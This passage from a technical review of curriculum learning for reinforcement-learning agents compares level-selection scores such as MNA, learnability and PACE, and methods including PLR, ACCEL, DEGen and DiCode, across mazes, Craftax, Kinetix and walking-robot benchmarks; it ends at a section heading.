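Rewards are discounted as usual. G_t(n) is large if the student reached a promising state and then did poorly from there. MNA averages G_t(n) over all steps t and over different values of n, with less weight on large n. It then sets the score to 0 for any level the student has never solved, since an overestimate of V could otherwise give an unsolvable level a high score.

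In the earlier example, MNA gives the mastered level a score of 0 despite the low prediction, because the student's total never falls from its best point. A prediction that is too high can still give a level the wrong score. If the best possible return is 0.5 and the student always gets it, but the network predicts 0.9 until the last step, the predicted total drops by 0.4 and the level gets a positive score despite having no regret.

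The paper tested the scores on three tasks: the standard maze, a version of the maze with a locked door and a key, and a task based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares. The table shows the success rate on hand-made levels, averaged over eight runs.

| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
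| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |

MNA made the most difference in the key mazes, where few random levels require the key but every test level does. Switching only the score to MNA raised PLR from 29% to 84%. With either of the older scores, PLR did worse than uniform random sampling, which reached 52%.

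SFL also did worse than PLR with MNA in the key mazes. The paper suggests that learnability may be too crude there because it depends only on the final outcome of each episode. A level that the student solves once in 20 attempts has a learnability of just 0.05. Its MNA score can still be high if the student often gets close and then fails.

In Sokoban, MNA did no better than MaxMC with PLR and much worse with ACCEL. A single unreachable box makes a level impossible, so most random levels are useless, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. The paper's explanation is that a score that selects for difficulty helps less when nearly every usable level is already difficult. MaxMC favors levels the student can solve, which may even be an advantage there.

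Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, added to PVL instead of replacing it. They split regret at a single step into three parts: error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in future value. PVL addresses only the first. Their score adds the error of a model that learns to predict what the student will observe next. It also favours levels where training seems to reduce estimated regret on other levels.

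On 12 hand-made mazes, their method's mean success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms after the same 10,000 updates, though it took 6% longer. The added term measures regret only indirectly, because a level can be hard to predict even when the student plays it perfectly.

### Rewards that are not simply success or failure

Learnability is calculated from a success rate, so it does not apply directly to tasks with partial success, such as a car covering part of a track or a robot walking some distance before it falls. Rutherford and colleagues also limit it to deterministic environments. If a coin toss decides the outcome of a level, learnability stays at its maximum even though the student can't improve.

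Because p(1 − p) is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, the natural extension is to measure how much the student's return varies between attempts. Monette and colleagues found that this was not enough, because in several tasks returns varied a lot on levels where the agent did very badly. Their generalised learnability therefore has two factors:

score = σ_level × N(μ_level | μ, σ²)

The first factor is the standard deviation of returns on the level. The second is a bell curve centred on μ, the mean return across the buffer, with σ² as the variance of the levels' mean returns. If two levels have equally variable returns, one whose mean return is σ away from μ scores about 61% as much as one whose mean return equals μ.

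Over ten runs in Craftax, a survival game with exploration, crafting and combat, SFL with this score outperformed PLR with MaxMC, the strongest earlier method on that benchmark. The score still relies on the environment being deterministic, and "intermediate" means close to the current average, which may not be where the student learns most.

Yuan and colleagues avoid returns altogether with PACE, which scores levels by trial updates. If the update to the network's parameters θ is a plain gradient step of size α, then

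improvement on the level ≈ (1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

To a first-order approximation, the improvement from a gradient step is the gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. That change is the step size α times the gradient, so the improvement is α times the squared norm of the gradient. In Craftax, PACE outperformed the strongest method it was compared with.

PACE measures learning progress and does not try to estimate regret. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because high regret shows only that improvement is possible, not that the student can achieve it now. They acknowledge that real updates do not follow the idealised assumptions. Noisy gradients also move the parameters, so PACE could give the coin-toss level a high score too.

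### How much of curation's success the scores explain

Curating random levels can help even when the selection scores measure regret poorly. Rutherford and colleagues tried a rule in SFL that gave the same score to every level the student solved only sometimes, and 0 to all others. This rule did worse than scoring by learnability but still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing levels that the student always or never solved, and ranking the rest added less.

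The best ranking also varied between tasks. A score close to regret, highest on levels the student rarely solved, worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that was highest on nearly mastered levels did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to learnability in XLand-Minigrid. The standard learnability score, p(1 − p), was the most reliable across both tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted it in 2026 because of the evidence against PVL and MaxMC.

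PVL and MaxMC do part of this filtering, since both tend to give low scores to levels the student never solves. This could explain some of PLR's gains where random draws include many unsolvable levels, but not its gains in car racing, where every track gives some reward. The overhead view and constant feedback in car racing may make the student's value predictions accurate enough for the scores to work better than in JaxNav, but Rutherford and colleagues did not test that case.

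PLR's success is therefore weak evidence that training on high-regret levels makes students robust. The experiments with true regret and the gains with MNA in the key mazes are stronger evidence, and those methods also choose among randomly drawn levels. Random levels can be much more useful when the score is accurate, but a poor score may fill the buffer with levels the student has already mastered.

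## How well uniform random sampling does without selection

If PLR's buffer mostly holds levels that the student has already mastered, a student may lose little by training on unselected random levels instead. In 2020, students that Dennis and colleagues trained with uniform sampling never reached the goal in Labyrinth or Maze. When Yuan and colleagues tested it again in 2026, students reached the goal in 68% of attempts on Labyrinth and 58% on Maze, after less than a tenth as many training steps. Results for uniform sampling depend heavily on details of the training setup. The later students trained on denser mazes, with about 74 walls instead of 25, and with different code.

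### Three versions of the maze experiment

Three code libraries implement the main methods for the maze task. Jiang and colleagues released the first, dcd, with their 2021 experiments. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) introduced *minimax*, which is much faster. Coward and colleagues then wrote JaxUED and compared all three libraries on the same kinds of test maze. The table gives the average share of attempts that reached the goal, with the standard deviation between ten runs.

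| Library | Uniform sampling | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 62% ± 5 | 52% ± 13 | 71% ± 4 | 75% ± 3 |
| *minimax* | 55% ± 5 | 63% ± 4 | 70% ± 3 | 73% ± 5 |
| JaxUED | 69% ± 5 | 61% ± 16 | 66% ± 9 | 72% ± 5 |

Versions of the *minimax* paper report different figures for robust PLR and ACCEL. The table uses 70% and 73%, which Coward and colleagues also quote. Another version reports 82% and 83%, which would put both methods more than 25 points ahead of uniform sampling.

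In dcd and *minimax*, selecting among random levels clearly beats sampling them uniformly. In JaxUED, uniform sampling is 3 points ahead of robust PLR and 3 points behind ACCEL, and chance could explain either difference.

PAIRED's learned generator beats uniform sampling only in *minimax*, where uniform sampling has its lowest score. Both of the newer libraries use a fairly strong version of PAIRED, because they give its generator an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.05, which Mediratta and colleagues found best for mazes with 0–60 walls. PAIRED also simulates twice as many steps as uniform sampling in these comparisons.

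### Why the baseline moves

Uniform sampling scores 14 points higher in JaxUED than in *minimax*, a difference too large to be chance. PPO tuning doesn't explain it, because both papers list the same PPO settings for uniform sampling, including the learning rate, the discount factor and 32 parallel environments.

One possible cause is that some episodes are cut off before they finish. PLR gives each parallel environment one level and runs it for 256 steps. If the student reaches the goal at step 100, it starts the same maze again, and the program abandons any unfinished attempt at step 256. Repeated attempts help PLR estimate the level's score more accurately. Uniform sampling has no score to estimate, so it doesn't get this benefit but still loses the ends of the unfinished episodes.

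Coward and colleagues point out that earlier libraries handled uniform sampling this way, which they call potentially flawed. JaxUED instead gives the student a new random maze each time an episode ends and carries unfinished episodes over into the next batch. The student therefore trains on more mazes. If each one takes 50 steps to finish, it plays about five in 256 steps instead of one.

This is only a possible explanation, because the JaxUED paper does not compare the two ways of handling episodes. JaxUED also lowers the learning rate during training, a setting that the *minimax* paper does not list, and the networks may differ. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the student's memory module with a newer design in *minimax*, uniform sampling rose from 55% to 58% and robust PLR fell from 70% to 66%, which shrank the gap from 15 points to 8.

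The wall limit has a large effect. In JaxUED's experiments, lowering it from 60 to 25 reduced uniform sampling's score by 15 points and PAIRED's by 44. Coward and colleagues describe uniform sampling as significantly better than every other method at the lower limit, but the evidence that it beats PLR is weak, because its lead is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

Tuning may favour one method over another. In *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately, with five runs per setting. For robust PLR they chose a learning rate three times as high as for uniform sampling, a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.995, and no entropy bonus for the student. JaxUED uses one set of PPO settings for all its methods, which matches the set that worked best for uniform sampling in *minimax*. This could explain some of robust PLR's weaker results in JaxUED, but neither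 paper isolates the effect.

In *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues raised the number of parallel environments from 32 to 2,048, and students trained with uniform sampling, PAIRED, and parallel versions of robust PLR and ACCEL all solved significantly more test mazes. They attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients. With more environments, students needed fewer updates to reach a given success rate but more environment steps. At 2,048 environments, 30,000 updates take about 16 billion steps, compared with 246 million at 32.

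Large batches might especially help uniform sampling when useful kinds of level are rare. If 1% of random mazes are of a useful kind, a batch of 32 new mazes contains at least one about a quarter of the time, while a batch of 2,048 contains about 20. In the experiment, larger batches helped all the methods, but this doesn't establish that they help uniform sampling most.

### What counts as equal training

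The libraries' results also differ because dcd and *minimax* compare students after 30,000 PPO updates, while JaxUED gives uniform sampling and both versions of PLR the same number of environment steps, about 246 million. For uniform sampling, these budgets are identical because each update uses 32 × 256 = 8,192 steps and the student learns from all of them.

Robust PLR with a replay rate of 0.5 uses half of its steps only to score new levels. ACCEL uses a larger share for scoring. At a replay rate of 0.8, four out of five batches it picks are replays, and each replay leads to another batch of edited levels. ACCEL therefore plays nine batches for every four updates, of which four are replayed, four are edited and one is new. The following table applies this arithmetic to the settings in JaxUED.

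| Method | Steps for 30,000 student updates | Student updates from 246 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 246 million | 30,000 |
| PLR | 246 million | 30,000 |
| Robust PLR | 492 million | 15,000 |
| ACCEL | 553 million | 13,300 |
| PAIRED | 492 million | 15,000 |

PAIRED's figures include the steps of both students but only the protagonist's updates. They exclude the steps the generator takes to build each maze.

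An equal number of updates therefore gives robust PLR twice as much simulation as uniform sampling, and an equal number of steps gives it half as many updates. Either choice can change the ranking. Robust PLR is 9 points ahead of uniform sampling in dcd, with equal updates, and 3 points behind in JaxUED, with equal steps. The code differs as well, so the budget may not be the whole reason. But robust PLR's improvement in 2021, when Jiang and colleagues doubled its training, suggests that the budget alone can shift its score by several points. (In the JaxUED row, Coward and colleagues followed the older convention for PAIRED and ACCEL, so those two methods had more steps than the others.)

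Ordinary PLR offers a cleaner comparison because it trains on every level it plays. In JaxUED, PLR and uniform sampling used the same number of steps and updates, and each took about 1.5 hours. PLR led by 3 points at the higher wall limit, which is about one standard error, and uniform sampling led at the lower limit. On this evidence, selection adds little or nothing in the maze task when uniform sampling is implemented well.

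Comparing the methods by running time gives a third result, which depends on the code. In dcd, 30,000 updates took 63 hours with uniform sampling and 119 with robust PLR, so uniform sampling could have made almost twice as many updates in the same time. JaxUED's simulator is so fast that scoring levels takes little time. There, 246 million steps took 1 hour with robust PLR and 1.5 with uniform sampling, because robust PLR made half as many updates. At that speed, robust PLR would need about 2 hours for the full 30,000 updates.

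In *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues removed most of the remaining delay with a parallel version of robust PLR, which plays new and replayed levels at the same time. A run took about 3 hours, the same as uniform sampling, and the trained agents solved 74% of the mazes, compared with 55% for uniform sampling. The parallel version used twice as many environment steps in that time, which adds little time on a graphics card but would matter with a slow simulator or a physical robot. Uniform sampling scored 69% in JaxUED, so much of the 19-point lead may come from an older implementation of the baseline.

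### Random levels in robot navigation

Rutherford and colleagues tuned PPO extensively for uniform sampling in JaxNav, then used the same settings for every other method, which favoured uniform sampling. With one robot, uniform sampling nearly matched the other methods in mean success and fell clearly behind SFL only on the hardest levels.

This can happen when most levels are easy. Suppose two students both solve 98% of levels every time, but on the remaining 2%, one succeeds in 80% of attempts and the other in only 30%. Their mean success rates are 99.6% and 98.6%, while their CVaR at 2% is 80% and 30%. Random JaxNav levels seem to be distributed somewhat like this. Among all the random levels SFL drew, including unsolvable ones, the median success rate over training was 99% and the mean was 69%. A student that samples uniformly therefore spends much of its time on levels it can already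 solve.

With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did not outperform uniform sampling. Rutherford and colleagues tested the students on 100 random maps and on hand-made maps with one, two, four or ten robots. They attributed the result to the selection scores, but two other features of the experiment may have contributed. They had tuned PLR and ACCEL only for one robot, and they scored each map by averaging the regret estimates of all four, so a map where one robot is stuck and the other three drive freely would get only a moderate score. Averaging is probably the weaker explanation, because SFL summed learnability over the robots, and a sum ranks maps the same way as an average when the number of robots is fixed.

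Uniform sampling was also competitive on Minigrid test mazes with at most 30 walls. The students had trained on mazes with up to 60 walls, so this result concerns easy test levels, whereas JaxUED's 25-wall experiment concerns sparse training levels. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that a Minigrid maze's difficulty depends heavily on its number of walls. A JaxNav map with few obstacles can still be hard because the robot has to control its speed and steering, which may be why SFL kept its lead on emptier maps there.

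Random levels can also be useful alongside selected ones. In Minigrid, SFL did slightly better when half of each training batch was fresh random levels than when it used only selected ones. In JaxNav, a higher share of selected levels worked better. These tests used three runs per setting. Monette and colleagues report more generally that selection methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels, although the theory behind robust PLR supports the opposite approach.

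### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Monette and colleagues summarised the evidence as showing that uniform sampling can compete in simple environments but falls behind in more complex ones. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their 2026 reruns. They used the JaxUED library and trained ten students per method in both Minigrid and Craftax, a survival game. Minigrid results are the share of attempts solved on 12 hand-made mazes, and Craftax results are the mean reward on 20 randomly generated worlds.

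| Environment | Uniform sampling | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 60% | 70% | 65% | 65% | 83% |
| Craftax | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 31.2 |

In Minigrid, the simpler environment, uniform sampling came last, but its deficit is uncertain because the confidence intervals for all the older methods overlap widely and results vary greatly between mazes. On Sixteen Rooms, uniform sampling solved 79% of attempts, while the two versions of PLR solved just over half. On a variant with fewer doors, uniform sampling solved 45%, PLR 89% and robust PLR 97%.

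Yuan and colleagues may have put uniform sampling at a disadvantage by how they chose their settings. They searched over buffer sizes, replay rates and temperatures and kept the values that did best on the 12 test mazes. Uniform sampling has none of these settings, so it could not benefit. They also list 30,000 updates and 245 million steps for every method, including robust PLR and ACCEL. For those two methods, both numbers can be right only if the step total leaves out the scoring steps or the update count includes batches that did not change the policy. The results therefore don't show which budget makes selection worthwhile.

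In Craftax, uniform sampling beat PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL on average, and it beat all three on 16 of the 20 worlds. The paper's text describes robust PLR as the strongest earlier method in Craftax, but uniform sampling ranks first in its world-by-world results. Craftax is far more complex than a maze, so complexity alone can't explain why uniform sampling fails.

A better explanation is how closely the training levels resemble the test levels. Monette and colleagues note that Craftax's test worlds come from the same distribution as its random training worlds. Uniform sampling trains directly for average reward on that distribution, while a regret-based buffer shifts training towards a different mix of levels. In Minigrid, by contrast, the test mazes have long corridors and regular rooms that randomly placed walls rarely form. PACE still scored higher than uniform sampling in Craftax, so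 a good selection rule can speed up learning even when the random training levels match the test distribution.

The choice of level distribution can matter more than how levels are selected from it. In their main comparison on legged robots, Gilewicz and colleagues found that on random terrain, uniform sampling over the full range of difficulty was outside the top group of methods for all three robots. Robust PLR and SFL, which selected levels from the same range, were also outside the top group for all three.

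*Beyond Fixed Tasks* shows how much results can depend on how training levels are drawn, using a four-room maze with a task involving a red key. When the sampler chose training mazes and tasks independently, agents trained with uniform sampling solved this problem in 6% of attempts, and those trained with robust PLR solved it in 62%. When the sampler chose tasks to suit each maze, the rate for uniform sampling rose to 28% and the rate for robust PLR fell to 20%, although its confidence interval ran from 0% to 80%. On several harder problems, such as one with nine rooms and a blue key, neither method succeeded with either sampler.

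## Large level spaces where useful levels are rare

Selection can only choose from the levels that the sampler supplies. If a share q of random levels is useful to the student, N independent draws contain at least one useful level with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

In JaxNav, SFL draws 5,000 levels at a time and keeps 100. The table shows what it can expect to find.

| Share of useful levels | Chance of at least one in 5,000 draws | Draws needed to find 100, on average |
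|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Almost 100% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 100 million |

SFL can therefore fill its buffer with useful levels only if at least about 2% of random draws are useful. If one in a million were useful, 200 rounds of drawing would have a 63% chance of finding one. But SFL replaces its buffer every round, so that level would stay in the buffer for only 50 updates, alongside 99 others.

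A faster simulator helps less than it might seem. If a useful level needs several parameters in the top tenth of their range, each extra parameter with this requirement makes useful levels ten times rarer, which offsets a tenfold increase in draws. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* warns of this problem, noting that useful levels can become combinatorially less likely as the design space grows. The share of levels that are useful matters, rather than the total number. There are more than 10^47 small mazes, but students still learn well from random ones because a good share of them are useful.

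### Small random edits

ACCEL doesn't need the sampler to produce a hard level in one go. In the version that *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* recommends, it starts from the simplest levels available and repeats these steps:

1. In a minority of rounds (20% in mazes, 10% on walking terrain), the generator supplies a new simple level, such as an empty room. The student plays it without training, and the level enters the buffer if its score is high enough.
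2. In all other rounds, the algorithm replays a level from the buffer, chosen by PLR's rule, and the student trains on it.
3. The algorithm copies the replayed level and changes the copy at random. In a maze it makes five changes, which can add or remove walls or move the goal.
4. The student plays the copy without training. The algorithm scores it by positive value loss and keeps it if the score is high enough.

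This can reach levels that independent draws almost never produce. In the earlier case, only one random level in 10 billion is useful, because a useful level needs ten features that each occur in one level in ten. Suppose the search starts from a level with none of these features, and each edit redraws one of the ten at random. The edited copy replaces its parent only if it has more of the features. The first feature takes about 10 edits, because redrawing any of the ten can add one. The last takes about 100, because an edit has to pick the one missing feature and redraw it successfully. The whole process takes about 290 edits.

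This calculation assumes that each feature raises the score on its own. If a level scored zero until it had all ten features, a level with nine would score the same as a level with none, so selection could not favor it and editing would lose its advantage. ACCEL therefore relies on regret varying smoothly between similar levels.

A level's score also changes as the student learns. Once the student masters levels with three of the features, the scores of those levels fall and copies with a fourth move up the ranking. The ACCEL researchers followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested the same student on it at four stages of training. The student could solve the 27th generation at every stage, even after only 5,000 updates. It got a high return on the 63rd only at the 15,000- and 20,000-update stages.

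The edits don't favor harder levels. On walking terrain, for example, an edit picks one parameter and raises or lowers it by a fixed amount, regardless of how the student is doing. Levels get harder only because harder copies tend to score higher and are kept.

An ablation in mazes tested how much each part contributes, with five runs of 10,000 updates per version. ACCEL solved 79% of test attempts. When the researchers replaced the edited levels with the same number of fresh random ones, it solved 58%. When they trained the editor by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring levels, it solved 74%, which is within the error of the result for random edits. In these mazes, editing mattered a great deal, but learning how to edit brought no benefit. (In a small grid world with lava, however, the researchers' tuning did favour the learned editor.)

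Editing can also make the levels too similar. In the lava grid, the researchers compared a 4,000-level buffer without fresh draws to a 10,000-level buffer with fresh draws in 10% of rounds. With the smaller buffer, a much larger share of the top levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the student did worse in tests.

### ACCEL in mazes

In the main maze experiment, ACCEL trained five students for 20,000 updates each, which took about 370 million environment steps, compared with about 330 million for robust PLR. Each student then made 100 attempts at each of 12 test mazes. Students trained by uniform random sampling solved 62% of attempts, robust PLR students 71%, and ACCEL students 90%. ACCEL still reached 88% when it started from random mazes with up to 60 walls instead of empty rooms, so the simple start made little difference here.

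ACCEL's lead over robust PLR was much smaller in the later comparison of three code libraries by Coward and colleagues.

The researchers also tested the same students, which had trained only on 15-by-15 grids, on much larger mazes. In random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, ACCEL students reached the goal in 53% of attempts and robust PLR students in 25%, while all the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the wall on their left. At 101 by 101, ACCEL students reached the goal in 8% of attempts, and students trained with robust PLR or uniform sampling each did so in 4%. These tests show that what the students learned carries over to larger mazes, but not how well ACCEL finds training levels in a larger space, since the space of training levels stayed small.

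### ACCEL on walking terrain

BipedalWalker is a harder search problem. A simulated two-legged robot has to walk across terrain described by eight parameters: the minimum and maximum values of stump height, stair height and pit width, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the exact layout. The robot senses its joints, its contacts with the ground and the distance to nearby obstacles, and it loses 100 points if it falls.

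The researchers trained ten students per method for 30,000 updates, or about 2 billion steps for both ACCEL and robust PLR, and tested each student 100 times on every type of terrain. Averaged over the middle half of the results, ACCEL's return was close to 75% of 300, the return counted as optimal. This was almost three times the return of robust PLR, the next best method. The table instead gives plain averages for five terrains and omits the easy standard one.

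| Method | Mean return, five harder terrains | Mean return, stumps |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | −45 | −76 |
| Uniform random sampling | 21 | −5 |
| Robust PLR | 62 | 8 |
| ACCEL, starting from random terrain | 106 | 45 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 180 | 189 |

Random edits alone raised the average from 62 to 106, and the easy start raised it to 180. The easy start mattered much more here than in the mazes, probably because random terrain is so rarely easy. In ACCEL's starting levels, stumps and stairs are no higher than 0.4, out of a maximum of 5, and the other parameters have similar limits. If each parameter is drawn independently from its full range, fewer than one random level in 100 million meets all these limits. Somewhat harder levels can also be useful to a beginner, but the researchers suspect that a large share of random terrain was no use for learning, and that students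 facing it may have settled for standing still to avoid the penalty for falling.

The easy start also requires a designer who knows which settings are easy. The researchers acknowledge that this may not always be possible, since in a game like hide-and-seek, levels that are simple for the agent may be complicated to design. They also didn't train a student on easy terrain alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain without selection. Gilewicz and colleagues later tested this on four-legged robots.

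The PAIRED result says little about learned generators in general, because this version gave the generator no entropy bonus.

In a second experiment, the researchers used only five of the parameters and trained students for 50,000 updates. They then tested the students on terrain that combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. Students trained with ACCEL, which edits levels, crossed it in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for robust PLR students.

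### When most random levels are impossible

Randomly editing levels does not always beat curating random levels by this much, even when good levels are scarce. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, most pairs of independently drawn tasks and levels are impossible. For example, the task may be to open a red door in a level that has none. Uniform sampling almost always failed, but ACCEL did only about as well as robust PLR on average.

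ACCEL did better on the hardest problems, as measured by CVaR. Its students also improved faster early in training on the 150 hand-made tests, but robust PLR had caught up on those tests by the end. Each method had five runs. Solvable pairs were evidently too rare for uniform sampling to work but common enough for a buffer to collect them.

The edits in this study were more elaborate than ACCEL's original ones. They could change the task as well as the level, and some used the student's partial progress. If a student completed two steps of a four-step task, one edit turned those two steps into a complete, easier task. Another started a new problem from the point where the student had stopped. A version called ACCEL-0 sampled only single rooms with one object and a one-step task, so all the complexity had to come from edits. It also performed strongly, which shows that a student can end up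 training on hard problems even when the sampler produces only easy ones.

### A generator that builds the maze during play

Editing levels works less well when a small change makes a level suddenly harder. In a maze with a key and a locked door, the student can usually walk around the door, so it needs the key only if the door blocks every route to the goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that mazes that require the key become harder to find at random as the grid grows, and that a learned generator then becomes necessary.

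The paper's own generator, DEGen, builds the maze while the student explores it, which avoids PAIRED's problem of a single reward after dozens of placements. The maze starts undefined. Whenever new cells come into the student's 5-by-5 field of view, DEGen fills each one with a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key or the door before the student makes its next move.

This lets the algorithm reward the generator throughout the episode. The usual regret estimates are averages over the student's steps, (1/T) × Σ_t G_t, where G_t is the estimate at step t. A generator that builds the whole maze first receives this average as one number at the end. In DEGen, the reward for generator action i is

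r_i = (1/T) × Σ G_t, summed over the student's steps between action i and action i + 1

The rewards add up to the same total, but each part arrives soon after the placements that may have caused it. Noise is also lower, because the generator never places anything in parts of the maze that the student doesn't see. The student's wandering makes the mazes more varied, which helps with another weakness of learned generators.

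However, building the maze during play lets the generator respond to the student's choices, so it could put a dead end on whichever side the student picks. The finished maze would then contain a better route that the student seems to have missed, even though that route might not have existed if the student had gone the other way. High estimated regret would therefore not mean that the student had made a mistake. The results suggest that this did not prevent useful training, but the method differs from the theory, in which the adversary chooses a complete level before play begins.

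The researchers trained eight students per method and tested them on eight hand-made mazes. For the key mazes, the training grids grew from 13 by 13 to 21 by 21, while the test mazes stayed the same, so any change in the results comes from training. The table shows the average share of successful attempts. All three methods scored levels by Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA).

| Training levels | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
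|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mazes, 13 × 13 | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| Key mazes, 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| Key mazes, 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| Key mazes, 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

In the small mazes, DEGen leads the better of the two random methods by only 3 or 4 points, about as large as the standard errors. At 17 by 17, it matches PLR. At 21 by 21, it solves nearly twice as many mazes as PLR, a difference of 37 points with standard errors of 3 to 5. The 21 by 21 result is the strongest recent evidence that a learned generator can beat curated random levels when useful levels are rare.

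DEGen's results depended on both how it built its mazes and which score it used. With the same MNA score, a conventional generator that built the whole maze in advance reached only 34% in plain mazes and 8% in small key mazes, compared with 76% and 52% for uniform sampling. When DEGen used either of the older regret estimates instead, it did no better than uniform sampling and usually did worse.

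ACCEL did worse than PLR in both of the larger grids. This fits the idea that edits need to be able to improve levels gradually, because adding a wall to a maze where the key is irrelevant usually leaves the key irrelevant. In Sokoban, an edit can add one more box and storage location, so difficulty grows in small steps. There, ACCEL with the older MaxMC score solved 51% of attempts and DEGen solved 49%, so random edits worked about as well as the learned generator.

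Differences in training time complicate the comparison. In the 13-by-13 mazes, a DEGen run took nearly 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of student updates, so they did not test whether PLR would catch up if it trained for as long as DEGen. PLR may even have had fewer updates than intended. Its runs were much shorter than the 11-hour runs of uniform sampling, even though PLR plays extra levels just to score them. This would make sense if PLR's update count included batches on which the student did not train. The runs on larger grids also used 15,000 updates instead of 30,000, so part of PLR's decline from 84% to 43% may come from shorter training, although DEGen's training was also halved.

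DEGen also needs an environment that it can build piece by piece. To do this, it has to identify which parts of the level determine what the student sees. That is easy in a grid with a small field of view but is likely to be difficult in 3D games and robotics, according to the paper. If the student sees the whole level from the start, as with the mouse looking for cheese, DEGen would have to build everything at once and would lose its main advantage.

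### Random physics problems

A vast level space can still contain enough useful random levels. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on random two-dimensional physics problems made from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Depending on the parts, this can mean driving a car, walking, grasping an object or playing pinball.

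Most random levels in this space are trivial or impossible. The generator discards any that an agent solves by doing nothing, but it can't detect the impossible ones, so SFL has to filter them out. In every round, SFL drew 12,288 random levels, and the agent trained half on the 1,024 most learnable of these and half on new random levels.

Matthews and colleagues trained five agents per method for 5 billion steps at each of three level sizes and tested them on 74 hand-made levels. SFL beat uniform random sampling at every size. On the largest levels, which had up to 12 polygons and 6 joints, agents trained with uniform sampling did worse than an agent acting at random. SFL needs extra play to score levels, but this is less than a tenth of its training steps, so it can't explain much of SFL's advantage.

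Learnability was high throughout training for the selected levels but low on average for random ones. SFL kept one level in twelve, so useful levels must have been fairly common, even though the number of possible physics problems is practically unlimited. This is why random curation could work here but not in the largest key mazes. It still became less effective as the levels grew. Progress on the largest ones was slow and uneven, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to a higher share of unsolvable levels.

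PLR and ACCEL, both using MaxMC, did no better than uniform sampling. The random levels were good enough for SFL, so PLR's weak results probably come from its score or how it refreshes its buffer. ACCEL's failure shows that random edits don't guarantee improvement either. The comparison did not include a learned generator.

Training on random levels also helped agents learn specific tasks later. In one hand-made level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on that level for 1 billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained on selected random levels succeeded in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level before, and became reliable after a little more training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this is unusual, as they saw it on only 2 of the 74 levels.

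### Levels written by a language model

Sometimes random levels all lack the same useful situations. In Craftax, a survival game, a new random level normally has a different map, but the player always starts with nothing. It has to gather wood, make tools and find iron before it can fight stronger enemies, so an agent that dies early never gets to practise those fights, whichever map it plays.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the language model Qwen3-235B to write new levels as short programs. A program can place resources and enemies, give the player equipment, change the rules of combat and set a goal. One level might provide a workbench and nearby iron so that the agent can practise making armour.

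The method, called DiCode, picks an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has either no variants or only variants that are still too hard. It gives the language model a description of this level and the agent's current success rates, and the model writes a new variant. A fifth of training always takes place in the ordinary game. The rest uses the new levels and older ones, which PLR selects by learnability.

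The researchers trained eight agents per method for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 unseen worlds. DiCode had a mean return of 48.6. The best method using random maps, uniform sampling with a new map for every episode, reached 41.6. Selecting maps with PLR or SFL did not improve on this. The biggest differences came late in the game. DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, which agents trained on random maps never did.

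DiCode could change the rules and starting equipment, while the other methods could only change the map, so they were not compared within the same level space. DiCode's budget of 2 billion steps also excludes the compute used to run the language model. But two variants of DiCode, with five runs each, help separate the effect of the larger space from that of directing the search.

In the first variant, the language model could still write any kind of level, but its prompt no longer included the parent level or the agent's success rates. The mean return fell to 41.1, about the same as uniform sampling of ordinary maps, so having more kinds of level did not help without information about the agent. This variant is the study's closest approximation to undirected sampling from the larger space, although a language model does not draw levels uniformly.

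The second variant kept that information but chose the parent level at random. Its agents retained most of the overall gain, with a mean return of 46.4, but defeated gnome warriors in only 0.6% of episodes. The choice of which level to build the next one from therefore mattered for the rarest skills.

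## The difficulty of random levels: evidence from legged robots

ACCEL did much better on two-legged walking terrain when it started from easy levels, but that experiment did not include a student trained only on easy random levels. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues added this control in a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots. They compared fourteen curricula on five robots: W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology; Unitree's Go1 and Go2; Google's Barkour; and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They ran each combination of curriculum and robot five times with the same PPO student, for a total of 350 runs.

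### The terrain and the two controls

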